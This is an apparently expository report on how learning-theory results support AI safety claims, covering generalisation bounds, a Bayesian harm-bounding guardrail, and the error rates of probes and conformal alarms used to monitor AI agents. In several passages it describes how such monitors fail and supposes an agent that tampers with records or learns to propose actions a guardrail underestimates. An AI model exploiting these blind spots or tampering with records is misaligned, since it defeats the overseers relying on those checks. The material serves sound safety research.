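# Guarantee, diagnostic or description: three kinds of safety claim from learning theory

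## What learning theory proves and what a safety claim must say

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how systems learn from data or experience. It covers how much data a learner needs, how well it will do on new cases, and which of many possible rules it will end up following. It matters for AI safety because modern AI systems learn most of their behaviour, and developers often discover what a system can do only after training it.

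Results from learning theory support safety claims in three ways. Some prove limits on what a system can do in use. Some give engineers a quantity to measure that may warn of a fault. Many more explain how learning works, and other people must then turn the explanation into a limit or a warning, if they can. Telling these apart requires a few terms and a clear idea of what a safety claim must contain.

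### The vocabulary of learning theory

Suppose a company uses a software agent to handle its email. The agent reads incoming messages, drafts replies, files attachments and forwards requests to colleagues. It is built around a *model*, a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible continuation or action. The model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that function, often billions of them in a neural network. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. It might be high when the model gives a low probability to the reply that an experienced employee wrote. Training lowers the average loss through many small changes to the parameters, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that the examples come from, such as the mix of invoices, complaints and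 meeting requests in last year's archive. If the company then wins clients who write in another language, or a fraudster starts sending it forged invoices, the agent faces a *distribution shift*, which means that the inputs it receives in use differ from those in training or testing.

Other terms describe an agent that acts over time. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does next from everything it has seen so far. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions, including the people who write in, the mail server and the staff. *Deployed behaviour* is what the agent does with the inputs and situations it meets in use, as opposed to in training or testing.

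A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis and revises those probabilities as data come in. Suppose the email agent considers two hypotheses about who approves invoices, the finance office or the head of each department. Its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, is 0.5 for each. It then receives an approval that has probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second. The *posterior*, the revised probabilities, gives the finance office 0.8, and a second message of the same kind raises that to about 0.94. For a neural network, the calculation is the same, but the hypotheses are settings of the parameters.

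A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of possible environments or rules it considers, and *realizability* is the assumption that the truth is in that class. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a coin example to show why this assumption matters. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, that the flips are independent, and that every bias is equally likely at the start. Its probability for heads on the next flip is then the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. If the coin really has a fixed bias, the predictions converge to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the truth is outside the class, and the predictions settle at one half, the best fit in the class. Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After seven flips the learner has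 seen five heads and gives the next head a probability of two thirds, just before eight tails in a row. The same thing happens at the end of every run, so the predictions never settle down.

One textbook theorem is typical of results in the field. The company has a list of |H| candidate rules for spotting fraudulent messages and tests each rule on the same n messages, drawn independently from one fixed source. If n is at least ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²), then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε of its error rate on the source as a whole. For a thousand rules, a margin ε of five percentage points and a failure probability δ of one per cent, about 2,450 messages are enough. The theorem does not require any of the rules to be correct, so it does not assume realizability. It does require a single unchanging source, and its conclusion covers only that source,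 so it no longer applies once the fraudsters change their methods.

That limitation matters more for a large neural network than for a short list of rules. Infinitely many functions fit the same training examples but differ elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), starts its questions about generalisation from this fact. Which of those functions a network learns depends on factors such as the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the data. Two versions of the email agent could therefore match on every archived message and still respond differently when a stranger asks for the payroll file.

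### The contents of a safety claim

In safety engineering, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses that definition and describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. "The email agent is safe" meets neither standard, because nobody could say what would make it false. A usable claim names the system, the harm, the circumstances of use and the strength of the assurance.

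The *system* means one version with one set of permissions. Replacing the underlying model, or letting the agent delete messages as well as send them, produces a different system. This is a practical problem because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications depend on models that an outside supplier can update without notice.

The *harm* must be specific enough to recognise, such as sending a confidential attachment to someone outside the company. A training loss is often a poor substitute for a measure of that harm. For example, a loss that compares drafts with employees' past replies penalises a clumsy greeting but may barely penalise a leaked contract if leaks were rare in the archive.

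The *circumstances* include who writes to the agent and what they want. A claim that holds when ordinary customers write to the agent may fail within an hour when people craft messages to trick it.

The *strength* of the assurance is how often, or with what confidence, the harm is avoided. "No more than one leak per million messages" is a weaker claim than "no leaks at all", because an average over many messages still allows individual errors. UK AISI notes that guarantees from learning theory usually allow a small fraction of failures, which the standard theory treats as randomly scattered, but that a sufficiently advanced system might control where its failures occur.

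A complete safety claim might be that this version of the agent, with permission to send but not to delete, will leak a confidential attachment in at most one message per million, whoever writes to it. The corresponding parts of the fraud-filter theorem are a set of rules, a kind of error, a source of messages and the numbers ε and δ. This resemblance makes it easy to turn the theorem into a safety claim without noticing that the claim replaces the error with a harm, or last year's archived messages with next year's incoming ones.

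### Guarantee, diagnostic and description

A **guarantee** is a theorem that bounds how a deployed system behaves under stated conditions. Similarly, a structural engineer can use a beam's dimensions, the strength of its steel and the placement of the load to derive a weight below which the beam will not give way. The proof covers loads that nobody has put on the beam, but it holds only if the steel is as strong as the supplier stated and does not rust. For the email agent, a guarantee would limit the rate of leaks for every stream of messages that meets some checkable condition.

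A **diagnostic** is a measurable signal of a fault, with known rates of missed faults and false alarms in the setting where it is used. A smoke alarm qualifies if someone has measured how often it stays quiet during a fire and how often it sounds over burnt toast, in rooms like the one where it hangs. The alarm doesn't limit how many fires start, but it is useful because people can act when it sounds, and the two error rates let them decide how much to rely on it. The email agent might have a score, computed from its internal activity, that tends to rise before the agent mishandles an attachment. That score is only a candidate for a diagnostic until someone has measured both error rates on the mail the agent will receive.

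A **description** is an account of how learning systems behave or develop, without a bound on deployed behaviour or known error rates. The theory of metal fatigue is an example from engineering. It explains how repeated loads, each far too small to break a part, can open a crack and lengthen it until the part fails. An engineer who knows this will check corners and rivet holes first, and will distrust a component that has passed only one strength test. But the engineer cannot work out from the theory alone how many flights a particular wing has left.

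This report uses these definitions to sort and judge claims, but they are not an established taxonomy. Published schemes use other categories. UK AISI groups its research questions by where learning can go wrong and by how theory can "predict, detect, or prevent" the failure. Detection is close to what a diagnostic does, but a prediction could rest on any of the three kinds of claim, and prevention describes what engineers do with a result more than the result itself. Lee and colleagues sort the arguments in safety cases into demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative ones, and they expect real cases to mix them.

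These three kinds of claim are not ranked from best to worst. A guarantee gives no protection if its conditions fail where the system is used, while a simple alarm with accurately reported error rates may prevent most of the damage. Descriptions are useful too. Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares present-day AI with early steam power. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people, and a committee of the House of Commons recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Engineers could adopt all of these before anyone had a theory of heat. Thermodynamics came decades later, and Hoogland argues that such understanding eventually becomes necessary because more powerful engines operate at temperatures and pressures outside all earlier experience. The analogy is a persuasive argument for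 developing theory, but it doesn't indicate how soon a comparable theory of neural networks will arrive.

One body of theory can yield all three kinds of claim. Fatigue theory is a description until engineers add upper bounds on the size of any existing crack and on future loads. They can then derive a guarantee that the crack will stay below its critical length for a calculated number of flights. Inspectors can use the same theory to decide where to point an ultrasonic probe, and the inspection becomes a diagnostic once they have measured how many cracks it misses and how often it reports one that is not there. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy expects a similar range of uses for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents: proofs that a design is aligned, a firmer basis for extrapolating experiments to new architectures and scales, and better intuitions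 even where nobody calculates anything, much as the concepts of heat and entropy help engine designers. Each result therefore has to be classified separately, whatever the theory's reputation for rigour.

### Two theories and their aims

Much of the safety interest in learning theory concerns *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Researchers have applied two mathematical programmes to this problem, singular learning theory and infra-Bayesianism. UK AISI includes open questions from both in its agenda. It puts total funding for its wider programme at £27 million and lists learning theory among the fields of the first 60 projects.

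Sumio Watanabe has developed *singular learning theory* (SLT) over more than two decades. Much of classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters always changes what the model does. This is false for neural networks. In a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out leaves the outputs exactly the same. Watanabe studied how Bayesian learning proceeds in such models, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to alignment, worries about developers' attempts to align systems by choosing their training data. The patterns they add this way may sit less deeply in the network than those behind its general abilities, and so break first when the data shift. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025)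 share this concern in their position paper *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that testing is insufficient, because two networks with equal scores on the training set can compute their answers in different ways, and that alignment needs a science connecting data, internal structure and generalisation. SLT is their leading candidate for a foundation, but most of its theorems concern Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by SGD. Murfet tells Filan that the step from one to the other has no rigorous justification so far.

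Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, signed "Diffractor and Vanessa". They wanted to know how an agent can learn and act well when the true environment is not in its hypothesis class. This is normal in the real world, which contains the agent itself and other agents that may be more complex than it is. In their approach, a hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. Such a hypothesis, or *law*, restricts which probability distributions the environment may use, and the agent prepares for the worst case among those that remain. The email agent might hold the law that genuine invoices from one supplier always carry a valid order number, and assume nothing about how anyone else writes. In a separate interview with Filan, Kosoy gave several reasons for wanting this in alignment research. It would clarify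 what learning means when no hypothesis is exactly true, remove an obstacle to formal guarantees, and help with agents that reason about themselves or face others who can predict them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy expects a proof to reduce doubts about a design to doubts about a model's assumptions, but not to bring certainty. People must still check those assumptions against the real system, since even a provably secure protocol does not help a user whose password is a birthday. Kosoy, who founded the programme, considers it unfinished. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) judges the known results of learning theory likely insufficient to solve alignment, and describes its own theorem, which gives an efficient learner for one special class of problems, as a small step.

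## Checking whether a theorem bounds deployed behaviour

A safety claim can go beyond its theorem if it refers to a different error or source of messages, as with the fraud filter, or to a trained network instead of an ideal learner. Six questions help to find these differences. Their order matters, because a theorem about a different system gives little assurance, whatever the answers to the later questions.

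1. *Is the theorem about the system that will run, or about an idealised learner?* Many proofs concern a learner that computes exact posterior probabilities, which a network trained by SGD does not do. Such a theorem can still help if someone also bounds the gap between the two. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), for example, bounds a language model's error by way of a simpler stand-in, and adds a term, estimated from the sample, for the loss that the substitution causes.

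2. *Does it bound an average, a running total or a single action?* The Bayesian generalisation error in singular learning theory is an average over inputs. Regret, which infra-Bayesian theorems bound, is a running total. If each leak costs one unit, a limit of 50 units a year still allows 50 leaks in one morning.

3. *Over which inputs or environments does it hold?* A theorem that holds "for any distribution" may still require the same distribution in training and in use. Lecture notes from the University of Washington make this point about PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the framework behind most bounds of this type.

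4. *Does it hold at a finite sample size, or only in the limit?* Error rates of 1/n and 100,000/n both tend to zero as n grows, but after 200,000 examples the second is still one half.

5. *Can anyone check its conditions?* Developers can count their training examples. They can run statistical tests for independence, although passing a test doesn't establish it. Nobody can look through a list of possible worlds and confirm that the real one is there.

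6. *Does its loss measure the harm in question?* If every leak counts as an error, a limit on the error rate is also a limit on the leak rate, though perhaps a very loose one. If leaks don't count as errors, there is no limit on them at all.

### A standard bound

The fraud-filter theorem has a one-sided version that is common in machine learning. Let H be a finite class of models, and let n examples come independently from one fixed source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

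true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The training error is the fraction of the n examples that the model gets wrong, and the true error is the probability that it makes a mistake on a new example from the same source.

The proof starts with a single model chosen before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the model's training error falls more than ε below its true error with probability at most e^(−2nε²). But training picks a model after seeing the data, and it may pick one whose training error is low by chance. The proof therefore adds up this probability over all the candidates, so the chance that any of them has a training error more than ε below its true error is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the extra term. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia prove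 a closely related bound in the same way, by allowing each model a small share of the total failure probability.

Suppose H contains 2^1000 models, one for each string of 1,000 bits, and we have a million training examples and a failure probability δ of 0.001. Then ln|H| is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 7. Their sum divided by two million is 0.00035, and its square root is 0.0187, or about 1.9 percentage points. A model that gets 1% of its training examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most 2.9%. Squaring the number of models, to 2^2000, only raises the margin added to the training error to 2.6 points.

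The bound does well on several of the questions. It applies to the trained model, however the developers found it within the class, because the proof covers every model in the class simultaneously. The sample size is finite and explicit.

But the true error is an average over the source, so a model can satisfy the bound and still fail every time on one message. Like the earlier version, the bound covers only the source of its examples. It also assumes that the examples are independent, which is doubtful for email because one message often answers another. The labels determine whether the error is related to harm. If they mark spam, the bound does not limit leaks of confidential files.

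The size of the model class is also a problem. A network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, belongs to a class of 2^16,000,000,000 models. With a million examples, the extra term is about 74, so the bound on the error rate is above 7,000%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains the usual way round this. Before seeing the data, one gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most one, and then replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights give back the original formula. If the weights favour models that compress into short files, a large network that compresses well can have a small penalty. A poor choice of weights loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The calculation needs little more than the training loss and the size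 of the compressed file.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reports that bounds for whole documents require compressing a language model more than a hundredfold, which ruins its performance. One alternative is to bound the average loss on each token (a word or piece of a word), given the text before it. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains bounds of this type that improve as models grow on a fixed amount of training data. These results are progress in explaining why large models generalise, but a low average loss over tokens is weaker evidence against harm than a low average over documents, because a leaked password may be only a few tokens long.

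Other recent bounds concern whole answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained a language model with four billion parameters on tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, where a program can check the answer. Their bound requires a description of only the change from the original model, so they first trained a large change and then trained a very small one to imitate it. The resulting lower limits on accuracy, which hold with 95% confidence, were within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and above the original model's accuracy in all four fields.

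The theorem from Zhu and colleagues also covers tasks with several steps if the environment responds predictably, or if its randomness follows a fixed rule. It excludes live software services and environments that change between training and deployment, and an email agent works with both. They state that their bounds apply only when the inputs in deployment follow the training distribution.

### A rare input that becomes common

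If a particular message accounts for one in a million messages from the training source and the model always fails on it, that adds 0.0001 percentage points to the true error. The margin in the worked example is nearly 19,000 times larger. A sample of a million messages contains this one once on average, and has a 37% chance of not containing it at all.

Now suppose a fraudster discovers the failure and sends the message repeatedly until it makes up 10% of the inputs in use. The same fault now adds 10 percentage points to the error rate. The model hasn't changed and the theorem is still true, but the error rate in use is several times the apparent bound of 2.9%.

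The bound extends to a new source if we also assume that no input is more than k times as common in use as in training. The error rate in use is then at most k times the true error. If k is 10, a limit of 2.9% becomes 29%. In the fraudster's case k is 100,000, so the limit exceeds 100% and is vacuous. Few developers could justify assuming a small k for a system that receives messages from strangers.

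Fresh data help more because the term for the size of the class drops out when the model is already fixed. With 10,000 independent labelled messages from the new source, the margin is 1.9 points at the same confidence, as tight as the bound from a million training examples. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for their setting. But the estimate from the new messages holds only while their source stays the same, and a fraudster will change methods after noticing that one has stopped working.

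### A bound on the harm from a single action

Some theorems address single actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm under the true but unknown hypothesis about the world. They intend the bound for a guardrail that checks each action before it runs and blocks it if the bound is too high.

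The analysis starts with a list of hypotheses, called theories. Each theory gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for whether a given action in a given situation will cause harm. One theory on the list is true, but nobody knows which. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability from the data so far.

Suppose the email agent proposes to send the payroll file to somebody who claims to be the new accountant, and the guardrail has three theories about such requests. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

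| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all are genuine | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Some are fraudulent | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Most are fraudulent | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Averaging over the theories gives a harm probability of about 0.10. If the third theory is true, the real probability is 0.90, so the average is far too low. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee whose majority outvotes the one member who is right. Using the highest estimate from any theory would always be safe, but a long list nearly always includes some far-fetched theory under which an action is disastrous. The mathematical problem is to decide which of the theories that predict harm to take into account.

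The first result assumes that the observations are independent and from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.), that the theories form a countable list and make different predictions, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. The true theory's posterior then tends to 1 as data accumulate, so after some number of observations, N, it is always the most probable theory on the list.

The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which is the second in the table, and uses that theory's harm probability, 0.20, as the bound. After N observations, this bound is always at least the true harm probability, because the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger.

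The theorem guarantees the bound only after N and gives no way to tell whether N has passed, so a guardrail can't rely on the bound at any particular moment. If the third theory in the table is true, for example, the bound of 0.20 is far below the real probability of 0.90. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the true theory is not yet the most probable.

The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption. Each theory now assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and each observation may depend on everything before it, including the agent's actions. The posterior on the true theory may never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δ times its prior.

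If the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior probability does not increase on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 10% chance of reaching ten times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and expect a profit. So the chance is at most 10%. By the same argument, the chance of reaching 1/δ times the starting value is at most δ.

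The guardrail can therefore exclude very improbable theories with little risk of excluding the true one. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every time and for every proposed action.

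Suppose each theory in the table has a prior of one third and δ is 0.1. The theorem then applies only if α is below 0.033. With α at 0.03, the guardrail keeps all three theories and outputs 0.90, so it would block the payroll file under any sensible threshold. With α at 0.1, it would drop the third theory and output 0.20, but the theorem would no longer apply.

A weaker version of the bound needs no ranking. It divides the largest product in the table by δ times the prior of the true theory, which here gives 0.05 / 0.033, or about 1.5. This tells us nothing, since a probability can't exceed 1. The ranked version is much more useful, but the set of theories it keeps is harder to approximate than the posterior.

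Unlike the finite-class bound, this theorem can handle the fraudster, because it covers each proposed action whatever led to it, even a message that was rare in the past. The true theory may be that a fraudster will learn and adapt, but the bound depends on that theory being on the list.

### A test with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulation of a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Theirs has ten arms, each with a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and a single hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of places where its list and the hidden list both have a one, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 (2^10) possible hidden lists as equally likely.

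The bandit explodes if a single reward goes above a threshold, so the arms that give the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode ends when the bandit explodes, when the guardrail rejects every arm, or after 25 steps. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes under each guardrail, with several values for C, the harm probability above which the guardrail rejects an arm.

With α near 0, the guardrail from the second theorem rejected almost every arm, and the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail seldom rejected an arm, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail from the i.i.d. theorem was also very cautious, although the simulation violates that theorem's assumptions.

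For comparison, one guardrail was given the true harm probabilities. It nearly eliminated explosions when C was small enough, but at C = 0.1 there were many, because C limits the risk of each action and that risk accumulates over an episode. Twenty-five actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, have a 0.93 probability of causing harm at least once. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 1%, each action's harm probability would have to stay below about 0.0004.

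The researchers also let an agent choose arms at random, without a guardrail or explosions, and compared the bound with the true harm probability. The theory guarantees that the bound holds at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of the time. That is about 90% for α = 0.0001, but less than zero for α = 0.001, so there the theory guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theory required. But at those values it was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. Safer arms raised the overall rate, so a developer who looked only at that rate would miss the problem.

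The simulation is an ideal case for the theorem because the true theory is always on the list, its prior is known, and a computer can check all 1,024 theories. Even so, the guardrail was reliably cautious only when it lost most of the reward.

### The assumptions behind the harm bound

Outside a simulation, the hardest assumption to justify is realizability, that the truth is among the hypotheses. The finite-class bound doesn't need it. The second theorem also requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. With a million equally weighted theories and δ at 0.01, α must be below one in a hundred million. For an open-ended list, the designers would need a lower bound on the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true.

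Bengio and colleagues show that even a fair coin can cause the same kind of failure as the doubling runs of heads and tails. If the prior allows only two theories, one that puts the chance of heads a fixed amount above one half and one that puts it the same amount below, the posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. They note that for i.i.d. data the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions of the observations are closest to the truth. This is only partly reassuring, because a theory can predict ordinary email very well and still be wrong about which messages lead to a leak.

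The theorem also treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and the theories must define that event correctly. Suppose one theory describes actual harm and another describes recorded harm. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. If the agent deletes a complaint, the wrong theory will fit the records better. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the records first become inaccurate. It could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

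Another obstacle is that, for any realistic set of theories, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly or search every theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both approximately. The theorem would then apply to an ideal guardrail, and the deployed one could underestimate a risk. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The paper leaves open how to correct for such errors, and how to stop the guardrail from blocking too many harmless actions.

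*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports tests of guardrails that use a learned model to predict what an action will lead to. Giving the predictions a larger role didn't steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, some agents completed fewer tasks, and running costs rose substantially. These guardrails didn't use a posterior over theories, so the results don't count against the theorem, but they do suggest that applying it to a trained predictor instead of an ideal one needs separate evidence. A forum post about the harm-bound paper, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" more than a formal proof of safety, which seems right.

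A later theorem, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The paper counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail for a whole deployment raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. It groups the possible predictors by training loss. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, times the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share.

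They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes and their proposed training method never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. In one example, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. If the mistakes shared a cause, the chance of all 10,000 could be vastly higher.

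They also acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities, so it would miss a danger that the training data gave no reason to expect.

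## Checking whether a monitoring signal has known error rates

Diagnostics are attractive when nobody can check a theorem's conditions, but their measured error rates also depend on conditions. A signal that looks nearly perfect in a published test may be useless in practice.

### How to qualify a signal

Suppose the email company's engineers want to establish error rates for the score that may warn of mishandled attachments. They first have to define the fault precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. For example, they could define it as "the agent sends a file marked confidential to an outside address without a manager's approval."

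They also have to choose the unit over which they count errors. The chance of a false alarm grows over a task, as the risk of harm did in the bandit simulation. If each harmless action has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm and errors are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks with 10 actions will trigger at least one. Gao (2026) uses this calculation in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* to argue that error rates should be stated per task or request that a reviewer has to check, not per row of a data set.

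Next, the engineers need examples of both faulty and sound behaviour, with labels that don't depend on the score. If they review only the messages that set off the alarm, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses.

Building the score, choosing the threshold above which the alarm sounds, and measuring the errors should each use a separate set of examples. Otherwise a threshold, like a model picked for its low training error, may look good only by chance. Near-copies of the same case in different sets have a similar effect. In one public data set that Gao examined, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data.

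Then they count the errors and calculate the uncertainty. An alarm that catches 90 of 100 faults has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 95%. One that catches 18 of 20 has the same measured rate, but its interval runs from 68% to 99%.

Finally, they have to state the population for which the rates hold, such as this version of the agent handling this company's mail from existing customers. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows how the rates can change outside that population. It tests *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, as detectors of harmful requests. At fixed thresholds, five probes caught more than 92% of new harmful requests from the source used in training. At the same thresholds, they wrongly flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones, although they rarely flagged the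 harmless requests in another standard test.

The same procedure applies to any quantity that might serve as a warning, including estimates of the learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity from singular learning theory.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the email agent takes 1,000,000 actions in a year, and 100 of them are bad. An alarm with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of the bad actions and misses 10. It also sounds on about 10,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real. Reviewers would have to check about 112 alarms for each bad action they found. Lower false-alarm rates make a large difference:

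| False-alarm rate | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |

Many probes perform much worse than the one in the first row. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports on probes that detect mistakes in a model's use of software tools. At a threshold that catches 90% of the mistakes, the average false-alarm rate was about 34% for models with 70 billion parameters and 50–60% for models with about 8 billion. Such a probe might help with a mistake that occurs in one in three calls. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions, a 34% rate would mean about 340,000 false alarms a year at a million actions a year.

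Research papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't give the error rates at any particular threshold. An alarm for a rare fault needs a threshold so high that hardly any sound case exceeds it, and the detection rate at that threshold can be poor even if the AUROC is high.

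Gao found this in a test with an agent that received malicious instructions hidden in a software tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would follow them. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed them in at least one of up to ten attempts. In two other tests, detectors that combined a probe with information from the text did better. They had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93, and caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at the 5% threshold.

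A perfect result on a small test can also mislead. Suppose the alarm catches all of 300 known faults. If its true miss rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The engineers can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of faults, so 30 faults without a miss give a limit of about 10%. The calculation assumes that the faults are independent draws from the population of interest. Three hundred rewordings of one fraudulent email may provide little more evidence than a single case.

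The same formula works for false alarms. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the engineers would need about 30,000 harmless actions without an alarm. The email agent takes that many actions in 11 days, but someone would still have to confirm that they were harmless.

### Thresholds from conformal methods

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives provable error rates from a finite sample. Researchers mostly use it to attach a margin of error to predictions, but it can also set the threshold of an alarm.

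The engineers collect 999 harmless actions, called the calibration set, and score each one. They set the threshold at the 990th lowest score, and the alarm sounds for any new action that scores higher. Suppose the next harmless action is *exchangeable* with the first 999, which means the order of the 1,000 actions carries no information. If there are no ties, its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The alarm sounds only if the new score is among the ten highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%.

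In general, for n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) describes the same method for prediction. The method doesn't require knowing how the model works, and the score doesn't have to be good. With α set to 1%, a random score would also give 1% false alarms, but it would catch only 1% of the faults.

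To limit misses instead, the engineers would calibrate on known faults. If they use 99 faults and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, a new fault exchangeable with those 99 has a 10% chance of scoring below it and being missed. This does not limit the false-alarm rate, which depends on how well the score separates faulty actions from sound ones.

The conformal error rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. With 99 harmless actions and α at 1%, the recipe puts the threshold at the highest score in the set. There is a 37% chance that this particular threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 1%. For more confidence in the threshold they actually use, they need more cases. Gao gives the minimum as

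n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where δ is the permitted probability that the threshold's true error rate exceeds α. For a 1% false-alarm rate and 95% confidence, n must be at least 299. For a 10% rate it must be at least 29. In a test with an agent that used business software through a browser, Gao had only 23 independent sound cases and therefore set no threshold at all.

The rate is also an average over new cases, like the true error in the finite-class bound, so a rate of 1% overall could be 10% for a client who sends a tenth of the mail. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that no method can use a finite sample to control the error rate exactly for every individual case. Their method controls the error rate within each of a finite number of groups that the user names in advance.

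Like a PAC bound, the guarantee holds for any distribution, but only if that distribution stays the same between calibration and use. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out this limit for conformal methods. Gao's test with malicious instructions shows how large the resulting error can be. Using 100 sound cases, Gao chose a threshold whose false-alarm rate should have been below 8.9% with 95% confidence. In the final test, which used different tasks, the alarm went off on 14 of 75 sound cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

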